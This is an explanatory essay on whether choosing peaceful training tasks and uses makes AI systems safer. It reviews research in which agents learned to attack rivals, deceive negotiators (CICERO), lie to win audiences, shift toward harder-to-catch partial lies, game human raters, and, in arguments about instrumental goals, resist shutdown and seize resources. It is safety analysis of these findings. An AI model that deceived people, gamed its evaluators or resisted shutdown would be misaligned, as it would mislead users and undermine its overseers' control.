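# Choosing what an AI is built to do as a way of making it safer

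## The proposal and what it assumes

One proposal for making powerful AI systems safer is for developers to choose carefully what the systems practise on and what work they do afterwards. Supporters expect that a system trained on peaceful games, mathematics or medicine, and kept away from combat, persuasion and spying, would pick up goals that are less likely to cause harm. The idea is older than today's chatbots, and its supporters have presented it in forms ranging from a slogan about video games to research plans for machine learning.

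The slogan "Don't give your AIs guns" is the closing advice of *Artificial intelligence*, Mike Loukides's February 2017 essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just released *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), in which software agents gathering virtual apples learned to fire a beam at their rivals when apples were scarce. The result surprised many people, but not Loukides. He argued that a game that permits shooting will produce players that shoot, and that nobody should expect software to work out for itself that it must not harm others. He took the result as a sign that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning, and never out of fear or for fun.

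Taken literally, the advice is to limit the actions an agent can take. If an agent has no option to fire, no amount of training will make it fire. Loukides calls this remedy "hardly interesting" early in the essay, then recommends it in his closing lines. But he also writes that machines learn only what people tell them to learn, which implies that the problem was what the agents were taught, since they fired because the game rewarded them for it. A designer who reads him this way could leave the laser in and change the game so that firing is never rewarded.

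Removing the laser and filling the field with apples can both reduce shooting, but they differ in what the agent learns. Suppose that an agent gives up c apples to aim, hits with probability p, and gathers g extra apples after a hit while its rival is away. Firing raises the agent's score whenever p × g is greater than c. With c = 2, p = 0.5 and g = 6, each shot gains one apple on average. An agent without a laser never faces this choice. If the agent has a laser but the field is full of apples, so that g falls to 2, each shot loses one apple on average, and training makes shots rare. The difference matters when the agents move somewhere new. The agent that never had a laser has learned nothing about lasers, so its training gives no indication of what it would do with one. The agent from the full field may have learned not to shoot at all, or only not to shoot when it would lose more apples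 than it gains. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in that field, so watching the agent there will not show which one it learned.

### Good works and better odds

Ben Goertzel, who leads the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. In *The biggest A.I. risks*, a talk for the website Big Think, he assumes that nobody will rigorously control a system a thousand times more intelligent than its makers, but thinks people can still influence what it is like when it passes beyond their control. He would therefore rather superintelligence develop from an AGI that advances science and medicine, looks after the elderly and teaches than from one that spies, coordinates killer drones or works as an advertising agency. He presumably includes advertising because it gets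 people to do things whether or not those things are good for them.

Goertzel claims only to improve the odds. He opens the talk by ruling out any guarantee, and he puts no figure on the improvement, which makes the claim hard to refute and hard to weigh against the drawbacks of the choice. He was similarly cautious in 2012. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) says that they did not think anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, and looks for ways to make one more likely. Its nine headings include ethical instruction suited to the system's stage of development, and slow early self-improvement with people closely involved. None of the headings is the choice of application. That choice had become prominent by October 2025, when Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* listed the applications that form an AGI's early learning as one of three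 things that will shape its impact, along with its cognitive architecture and who owns and controls it. He recommends education, healthcare and science, and repeats that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

This proposal draws on an analogy with raising a child. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Goertzel says that a parent who raises a child like an attack dog risks the child turning on them, while raising it to be warm and compassionate often works. Shapira objects that it is hard to say how much of a child's compassion was there from the start. Goertzel grants that the capacity is inborn and that upbringing brings it out. He therefore wants an AI to have an architecture that has motivation at its core and tries to understand itself and others, then compassion among its top-level goals, and then an upbringing in which it does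 beneficial work with people.

Goertzel concedes a good deal in that answer. Good works come last on the list and depend on the other two items, so he does not promise that working in elder care would make a system safer if it lacked the right architecture and starting goals. He adds that the mainstream industry is not building systems of the kind he describes, so his argument applies less to present-day language models than the talk alone suggests.

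### How a trained system gets its behaviour

A modern AI system starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the outputs improve by some measure. A general-purpose model is usually trained first to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, and the result can work in many domains. A domain is a subject matter and setting, such as chess, protein structure or advertising. Each domain contains tasks, which are particular jobs with some way of telling success from failure, such as winning a game or predicting the shape of a protein. A narrow system has inputs, outputs and skills that cover a single domain.

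Developers then train the model further in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by trial and error in a training environment, a simulated or real setting with its own permitted actions and scoring. The score is called the reward, and training makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. Taking away the laser changes the permitted actions, while making it unrewarding to use changes the scoring.

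*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes how companies combine these methods. They use some examples and rewards to shape the model's values, and hope it generalises from them to the values they had in mind. They also give it tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, puzzles and programs that must pass tests, to improve its reasoning and its pursuit of goals over long periods. They do not intend these tasks to shape its values.

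However, the network does not store values and skills in separate sets of numbers, and training on code can also teach conduct. One way this happens is through reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained a model to follow a written description of good character, then put it through RL in coding environments that allowed such cheating. The model kept some of that character but still learned to misbehave, even when the researchers continued to reward it for following the description. That part of the study used only ordinary programming tasks, whose subject matter was harmless.

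What a system can do is separate from what it aims at. Shapira asks first whether a superintelligence could kill everybody and then whether it would, and Goertzel readily agrees that it could. Choosing a system's work is mostly an attempt to influence what it would do. Here, "goal" means the outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards as circumstances change, and implies nothing about inner wishes. A system's score does not reveal its goal. Two chess programs may win equally often, one because its training steered it towards checkmate and the other because its training steered it towards making the scoreboard show a win. Nobody will notice the difference until the second program gets access to the scoreboard.

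An instrumental goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests separately whether a model seeks power for its own sake and whether it seeks power as a means. The first test uses multiple-choice questions about power in scenarios with no obvious task to complete, and counts how often the model picks the power-seeking answer. The second test gives the model a job to do as an agent. A model could pick few power-seeking answers in the first test and still seek power in the second. Careful choice of training material might well keep a system from wanting power for its own sake, yet leave it with work that power would make easier.

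### Use, training and knowledge

"Build AI for medicine" is advice about at least three decisions: what people use a system for, which tasks developers train it on, and which subjects it knows about. Supporters often speak as if settling one settles the others.

A hospital can use a general-purpose model to summarise patient records while an advertising agency uses the same model to write slogans. The model's weights usually stay fixed during this work, so it learns nothing lasting from helping the hospital. Goertzel instead assumes a system that matures through its work, as a child does, so using it also trains it. Use can still affect a fixed model's goals, but in a more limited way. *How to Count AIs* treats an AI's goals as generalisations from its training text, both kinds of reward, the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment it works in. A benign deployment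 controls only the last three.

Choosing training tasks is closer to what Loukides meant when he wrote about what machines learn, but choosing a subject doesn't determine which conduct is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) uses RL to instil chosen traits across many domains, including mathematics and strategic games with opponents and hidden information. A cautious reader of Loukides might have excluded those games. One of the traits is pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, and another is taking initiative only in steps that people can review and reverse. This approach is an alternative to choosing a peaceful subject, since it rewards the chosen conduct in every domain, including competitive ones.

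A model that has read a library knows a great deal about war, even if it was never rewarded for fighting. The most important knowledge here is a human model, meaning a system's internal knowledge of how people think and react. Loukides wants machines to have some of it, because a machine that is allowed to shoot wolves but not people has to tell them apart. Goertzel wants a lot of it, and would rather see an AGI that understands human values and culture become superintelligent than one that does not. The same knowledge also helps a system persuade and deceive. A chess program has no human model and can do neither, but it also cannot look after the elderly. Designers therefore have to choose between giving a system the kindly occupations on Goertzel's list and limiting what it knows about people.

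### Ngo's version for machine learning

The researcher Richard Ngo developed a version closer to engineering in *Shaping safer goals*, six posts from around 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. He aims to "shape" agents towards safer motivations without having to specify them exactly. Ngo calls all the techniques speculative brainstorming and says he is not confident in any of them as research directions.

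He starts from the idea that AGI might come from large simulated worlds where many agents compete. The official reward could be trivial, such as virtual food, while the agents learned their important skills and motives from dealing with one another. A designer who inspected only the reward would miss most of what the agents were learning.

Ngo then ranks four kinds of training from the safest and most difficult to the easiest and most dangerous: answering questions in language, RL on limited tasks such as games, RL on general tasks in big simulations over long periods, and competition among many agents. He suggests using them in reverse order. Competition would produce a capable system, which developers would then move in stages to the safer kinds, doing as much of the remaining training there as possible. This works only if the safer kinds are hard mainly at the beginning, and only if the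 system does not carry over dangerous traits. He is very uncertain about the second condition, and illustrates why with an agent that acquires a settled drive to amass resources in early training and is then fine-tuned to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent would look like a good chief executive whether it had lost the drive or had kept it and was behaving well until it had more power. The second outcome requires only one inference beyond what the agent has already learned.

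### What has to be true

The proposal first assumes that a benign task yields benign goals. Reward depends on what a system does, and different goals can produce the same highly rewarded behaviour, as in the example of the field of plentiful apples. How training selects among these goals is poorly understood. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that research on how RL systems generalise has focused mostly on their abilities and much less on their values, and that little is known about how a long sequence of training stages shapes the finished model's values.

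The proposal also assumes that the goals stay benign outside the task. In capability generalisation, skill learned on one kind of task shows up on tasks that the system never trained for, but good goals may not carry over with the skill. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new setting while pursuing a goal that its designers did not intend. An apple-gathering system that was peaceable in training might do this in a year of bad harvests. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples produces broadly bad conduct. It supports the proposal by confirming that the choice of training material matters far beyond the task, but it also means that a small mistake in that choice can affect behaviour elsewhere.

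The remaining assumption is that a system limited in this way is still worth building. Tight limits make the other two assumptions less important, since a program that can only output protein structures hardly needs good goals. But they also remove much of what people want from AI, and Ngo ranks the safer kinds of training as harder to get results from. Goertzel himself does not favor tight limits. He told Shapira that internet access is part of what makes OmegaClaw, his team's experimental agent, interesting, and that a comparable isolated system with limited data is much less interesting. It may also be unclear where the limit lies, since Goertzel and Pitt found no agreed border between narrow and general AI.

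## What competitive and violent games teach an agent

Loukides's slogan rests on the assumption that an agent that trains with a weapon will learn to use it. We can check this against the experiment behind the slogan, because Joel Leibo and his DeepMind colleagues kept the weapon and changed the other conditions. For *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they built two simple games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and trained pairs of agents in many versions of each.

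### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players on a grid collect apples worth one point each, and every apple they take grows back after a fixed delay. A player can walk, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. A hit earns nothing and costs the victim no points, so a player benefits from firing only by having the apples to itself while the rival is out. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, they measured aggression by counting how often the agents fired while both were in play.

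Agents became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or a hit kept the rival out for a long time. They were less aggressive where apples were plentiful or the time out was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceable agents against aggressive ones to see what each pairing earned. Most of the versions that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. The researchers call the two motives for attacking greed and fear. Greed is the prospect of taking all the apples. Fear, which here describes the payoffs and not a feeling, is the prospect of being the only one who doesn't shoot. Two aggressive players take turns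 knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceable player facing an aggressive one gets none.

Wolfpack has a more violent theme. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius scores. A capture with both wolves nearby can score more than a lone capture, on the reasoning that two wolves can better guard the carcass from scavengers. Raising this bonus or widening the radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. The wolves cooperated only with each other, and the goal in every version was to kill the prey, but the amount of cooperation depended on how the game rewarded a kill.

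The agents' design mattered too. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to larger networks' ability to learn harder skills, such as hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples, or hunting as a pair rather than alone. A game that looks peaceful with small networks may therefore not stay peaceful with larger ones. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also attacked more, since shooting takes time now but brings in apples later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

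*MAgent* (2017), a platform for training very large numbers of agents together, includes a similar game in which agents could eat scarce food or kill one another to monopolise it. They learned to rush for the food first, and to attack each other when they came close.

### When a shot pays

Some made-up numbers show why scarcity has this effect. Suppose a field grows A apples per step and two agents share them equally. Each agent has to walk between apples, so it can gather at most 0.5 per step. It therefore gathers the smaller of A/2 and 0.5 per step when both agents are in play, and the smaller of A and 0.5 when it is alone. Aiming at the rival and hitting it twice takes 6 steps, during which the shooter gathers nothing, and the rival then stays out for T steps. The shooter's net gain is the extra apples it gathers per step while alone, times T, minus the apples it would have gathered during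 the 6 steps.

| Apples grown per step (A) | Steps the rival stays out (T) | Extra apples while alone | Apples lost while aiming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (scarce) | 25 | 25 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 2.5 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | +1.9 |
| 1.0 (plentiful) | 25 | 25 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.2 (scarce) | 5 | 5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.5 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | −0.1 |

With a time-out of 25 steps, shooting benefits an agent as long as the field grows fewer than about 0.81 apples per step, but with a time-out of 5 steps it never does, however scarce the apples are. The example leaves out return fire, which would give each agent another reason to shoot first, but it still matches the pattern that Leibo and colleagues found. The laser is the same in every row, so whether the agent fires it depends on the reward structure.

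The calculation would also be the same if the beam weren't a weapon. Suppose the apples are customers and the beam is a false rumour that takes six days to spread and closes a rival shop for 25 days. An agent trained on this game would learn to spread rumours. A game's theme doesn't determine which behaviour it rewards, so a developer who screens training tasks by theme could reject the laser game with plentiful apples, where agents have no reason to fire, and accept the shopkeeping game, which rewards lying.

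### Honesty in a game of betrayal

Developers sometimes keep a competitive game and try to train out the bad conduct. Meta tried this with CICERO, a system it presented in 2022 that plays Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which players negotiate and make and break alliances. Meta's researchers wanted CICERO to be largely honest and helpful to the people it negotiated with. They trained it on a selection of truthful messages from their data, and to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. One of the researchers said publicly that CICERO would never intentionally backstab an ally.

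In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found many examples of deception in records of CICERO's games that Meta's paper had not reported. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, a definition that doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England trusted it, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. It won that game with more than twice the territory of the runner-up. In other cases it dropped agreements when they no longer helped it. It agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking Russia, and explained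 that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a ten-minute system failure, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that CICERO deceived people, but not how often. They also probably have different causes. Matching messages to CICERO's current plan makes a promise honest when it is sent, but CICERO can still break it if it finds a better plan next turn. That could explain why it abandoned the demilitarised zone. Park and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the North Sea case, because CICERO made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. The girlfriend excuse may have been the kind people type in online games, with no strategy behind it, although Park and colleagues note that it could have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

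Their description of CICERO as an expert liar also needs some qualification. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that CICERO can win most games of Diplomacy, but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion, which the paper says would require keeping its words and actions consistent. Some of the broken promises may therefore reflect weak play rather than a talent for deceit, though they still harm players who relied on them.

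Park and colleagues recommend collaborative training tasks over competitive ones because a model is likely to learn deception if its training data contains many examples of it or if training regularly rewards it. They argue that games like Diplomacy, poker and the strategy game StarCraft II reward it. Pluribus, a poker system, learned to bluff people into folding, and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar learned to send troops somewhere as a distraction. Meta chose Diplomacy because it wanted a game that requires cooperation with people and that a system can't master just by playing against itself. Park and colleagues reply that a collaborative game would have served this purpose, and suggest that an ethics board could have raised the point. They also argue that a system that plays only one game can still do harm, because the research behind it can help others build deceptive products.

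The recommendation is reasonable, but their survey contains no experiment that trains similar systems on collaborative and competitive games and compares their honesty. The survey also includes deception in tasks that sound peaceful. In 2017 a Meta system trained to bargain over items learned to feign interest in ones it had no use for, so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up. At OpenAI, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the approval of people who watched through a camera. The task had no opponent, but the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In both cases, as in Diplomacy, the system scored better when a person believed something false. A developer could check any proposed task for that feature, whether or not the task is a contest.

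Pan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure the trade-off between success and ethical conduct. An agent plays through text stories, choosing from a menu of actions at each step, and earns reward for achieving the story's goals. Park and colleagues report that agents trained by RL with no ethical restraint achieved the most goals and also behaved unethically most often. Language models of the time, such as GPT-4, faced a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving well. Language models have changed a great deal since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of them. But they remain a clear example of a game whose score rewards bad conduct, so an agent trained only on the score will tend to learn it.

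### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three peaceful tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

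For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o checked each test message for misconduct, such as claims that did not match the product description. El and Zou say the misconduct appeared even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

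The table gives the results for the version with the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, measured in percentage points above 50%, which would be a tie.

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
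| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
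| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in every one of the ten rows except Llama's disinformation on social media. Training without the comments gave the same pattern. Some of the lies were small. A pitch for a watch case said it was silicone, which the product description did not mention, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. In elections, a statement that had praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". El and Zou count populism as misconduct because it oversimplifies and divides, though they grant that it can express what people really think.

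The percentages in the paper's summary sound more dramatic than the figures in its table. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to roughly 13, but repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches already gave counts that differed by a few. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

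El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by personality. On average, populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% in relative terms. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They compared the trained models only with their untrained versions. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the extra training itself and how much from the competition.

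Still, the direction of the results has a plausible explanation. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they could not catch invented details. Like firing in the apple example, lying carried no penalty, and it could win a customer. The persuasion also worked on people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales texts, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. El and Zou think that real customers might make lying less profitable, since they can bring outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which would change the reward without changing the subject of the training.

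El and Zou's attempt to train one of OpenAI's models shows the weakness of screening training tasks by subject. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task because of its content. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract engagement, although the method was the same and the misconduct similar. They call the result emergent misalignment in their subtitle, but they measured conduct only in the tasks that the models had trained on.

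### Whether the conduct leaves the game

A defender of competitive games can answer that bluffing is part of the rules. People generally accept it from poker players, most of whom know not to deceive people outside the game. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) takes this view of its own language model, which was trained to play Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly play werewolves who kill the villagers, while the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. The paper stresses that the model learned to deceive in a setting where players accept deception, as they do in poker. But a model that learned to deceive in a game might do so elsewhere, and finding out requires a test outside the game.

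He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on Werewolf and two other games with hidden roles. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then went through RL against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, with a reward that depended on winning or losing. Its win rate in the three games rose from 33% to 57% after the imitation and to 81% after 180 rounds of RL.

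The model also changed how it lied. When it played on the hidden side, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after 180 rounds of RL and 40% after 240. Statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. He and colleagues explain that the other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but cannot refute an accusation in the same way. Nobody had set out to teach the model this change, but it helped the model win.

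To see whether any of this carried over, the researchers used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. They ran 290 conversations at each stage of training. Another language model played the human and judged the answers.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
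| After imitating winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of RL | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds of RL | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A partial lie here means concealing something or equivocating. RL on the games made outright falsehoods rarer and partial lies more common, while the share of truthful answers did not change significantly from the level after imitation. The model thus moved towards a kind of dishonesty that is harder to catch, as it had in the games. This is evidence against the claim that conduct in games stays there, although the model did not become less truthful overall. The untrained model told more outright falsehoods than any of the trained versions. The improvement after imitation may be partly due to the stronger models whose turns it copied, and the answers at that stage were also only about half as long.

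The skill of deceiving carried over less well than the style. When the model played the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma, its training opponent, rose from 52% to 74% over 180 rounds of RL, but its win rate against a model it had never met in training stayed at 37.5%. Cooperation carried over better. On the majority side, where players share information and look for the hidden opponent, its win rate against the new model rose from 41% to 57%. He and colleagues suggest that deceptive strategies may transfer only if the model trains against more varied opponents. If so, a developer who broadened the training to make a better player might also produce a better deceiver.

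The study used one small family of models and one test of honesty, with language models as judges. Hidden-role games reward talking, not shooting, so the results are more relevant to Goertzel's worry about spying and advertising than to Loukides's worry about guns. He et al. advise anyone who trains social agents this way for use outside research to monitor them for deception both in and out of the games.

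Developers may also have reasons to reward influence more directly. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewarding only wins and losses does not reliably teach language models to play such games, because the final result is too sparse and noisy a signal. Adding rewards for reading other players and for influencing them improved play, and human judges then rated the model's behaviour as more persuasive and more socially useful. Rewarding only wins and losses worked better for He and colleagues, possibly because their model had first imitated winning players. The reward for influence is close to the one El and Zou gave their models, and the judges' approval is a reminder that people often want this skill in an assistant.

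Google DeepMind continues to train agents in competitive worlds. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players trade, form alliances and fight in one shared universe. DeepMind wants agents that can keep learning, remember over long periods, plan over weeks or even years, and negotiate and compete with many others. The work begins in an offline copy of the game, away from live players, then moves to a related game, EVE Frontier, to study how people and agents can share a world. Moufarek and Bolton say DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once their capabilities are mature.

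An offline copy of EVE protects players from whatever the agents do while learning, but it doesn't determine what the agents learn. This matters because DeepMind hopes that skills from games will eventually help with real-world problems. The game's theme also isn't a reliable indicator of the risk, because EVE mixes commerce and war. An agent could learn to keep its word as the escort of a merchant convoy, or to cheat its partners as a peaceful trader, depending on which conduct its training rewarded.

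## How a harmless task can lead to harmful plans

In the games described so far, agents did harm because a rival or a listener stood between them and a reward. Many tasks on a list of safe occupations, such as proving theorems or filtering spam, involve no such person. But some means, such as computing power and staying switched on, help with nearly every goal. A capable system's plan for a harmless task may include securing them, and this can harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

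### The chess-playing robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) opened his paper *The Basic AI Drives* by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answered that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources regardless of the danger to others. He chose chess because it sounds harmless. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he responded to an earlier speaker who had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines.

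The argument starts with a chess-playing robot that can act beyond the chessboard and takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so plans that keep it running work better. Extra computers let it examine more moves, and improved software helps in every later game, so plans that obtain them also work better. If someone changed its goal to winning at checkers, it would win fewer chess games, so plans that protect its goal work better too. None of these steps depends on chess, and Omohundro says he doesn't care what the goal is or whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover. He calls these tendencies drives, but they are features of the best plans and don't require the system to fear death or love power.

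Omohundro expects advanced systems to pursue goals this consistently because inconsistency wastes resources. An agent that prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. He thinks that a system able to redesign itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economics. This part of the argument applies less clearly to systems that developers train and then leave unchanged.

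The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of his cases, an AI with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth into paperclip factories. In another, an AI that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computers, including the people who wanted the answer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had imagined a similar case earlier. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* notes that Bostrom doesn't expect the paperclip disaster itself to happen, but uses it to illustrate the danger of building superintelligent machines without knowing how to make them safe. The claim that very different goals share many of the same instrumental goals is usually called instrumental convergence. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception, the goal of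 using as few resources as possible, which would limit an AI's growth.

Omohundro complains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew can follow the argument while very smart people still dispute it. One reason to dispute it is that chess programs have existed for decades and none has resisted shutdown. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that none ever will, however much computing power it has. A chess program searches through positions on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. "Stop the operator from reaching the plug" isn't a chess move, so the program can't consider it.

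This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it identifies a condition for Omohundro's argument to apply. The system must be able to represent the operator and the plug, and to do something about them. A general-purpose model that plays chess through a computer's command line may meet both parts of this condition, even though its task is the same. It was trained on text about operators and plugs, and it can type commands that are not chess moves.

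### Two strawberries on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of advanced AI, uses a task with an even smaller result. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. The result would be harmless, but nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would first have to invent ways of building living tissue far more precisely than biologists can today. Those methods could be used to build many other things. A developer who asks only whether the result is harmless will miss that even a trivial goal can require great power.

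The instruction to do nothing else is itself difficult. Suppose the AI's score depends on the probability that the plate holds two matching strawberries, and that it has reached 99%. A better microscope might bring this to 99.9%. Locking the room would stop anyone from eating them. If extra certainty raises the score and effort doesn't lower it, the AI always has a reason to take another step, even though the goal is only two strawberries.

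The AI can't literally copy the strawberry and do nothing else, since it has to get the atoms from somewhere and its inventions would themselves change the world. An AI that cared about people might also fail the task, because it would have to stand idle afterwards while people it could have saved died. Neither problem changes the point that a harmless task can require powerful tools, which applies equally to useful work. Medicine is one of Goertzel's favoured occupations for AI, and some of its goals, such as repairing an ageing body, may need tools as powerful as the strawberry copier.

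### Counting the options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent collects from state s if it always acts in the best possible way. They then define the power of a state as

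POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. A state has high POWER if an agent there could do well at many different goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward merely for being in the state, before it has done anything. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of all later rewards into a weighted average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

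For example, an agent might stand before two doors, each opening into a hall. The first hall leads to one final state, where the agent stays forever, and the second leads to a choice of three. Each state's reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The agent gets an average reward of 1/2 from the first hall, since it has only one state to go to, but it can pick the best of three rewards in the second. The chance that all three rewards fall below a number x is x³, so the largest averages 3/4. The halls therefore have POWER of 1/2 and 3/4.

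Now take an agent with a known reward function and γ close to 1, so that it discounts the future very little. The moment it spends in a hall hardly matters, and the best policy is to head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and three of the four are behind the second door. The best policy therefore takes the second door three times in four. (With uniform rewards this share happens to equal the POWER of the second hall. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, the POWER would be 7.5 and the share would still be three quarters.)

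If the second door led to one final state instead of three, the agent would pick each door half the time. If it led to 99, the agent would pick that door 99 times in 100. But if the discount rate γ is close to 0, only the reward in the next room affects the agent's choice, so it again picks each door half the time, however many final states are behind them.

Suppose the first door stands for shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave, and the second for staying on. Most reward functions then favour staying on, although none of them explicitly rewards survival. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost ends the game in one final state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states make it best to avoid the ghost, including ways unrelated to the game's real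 score.

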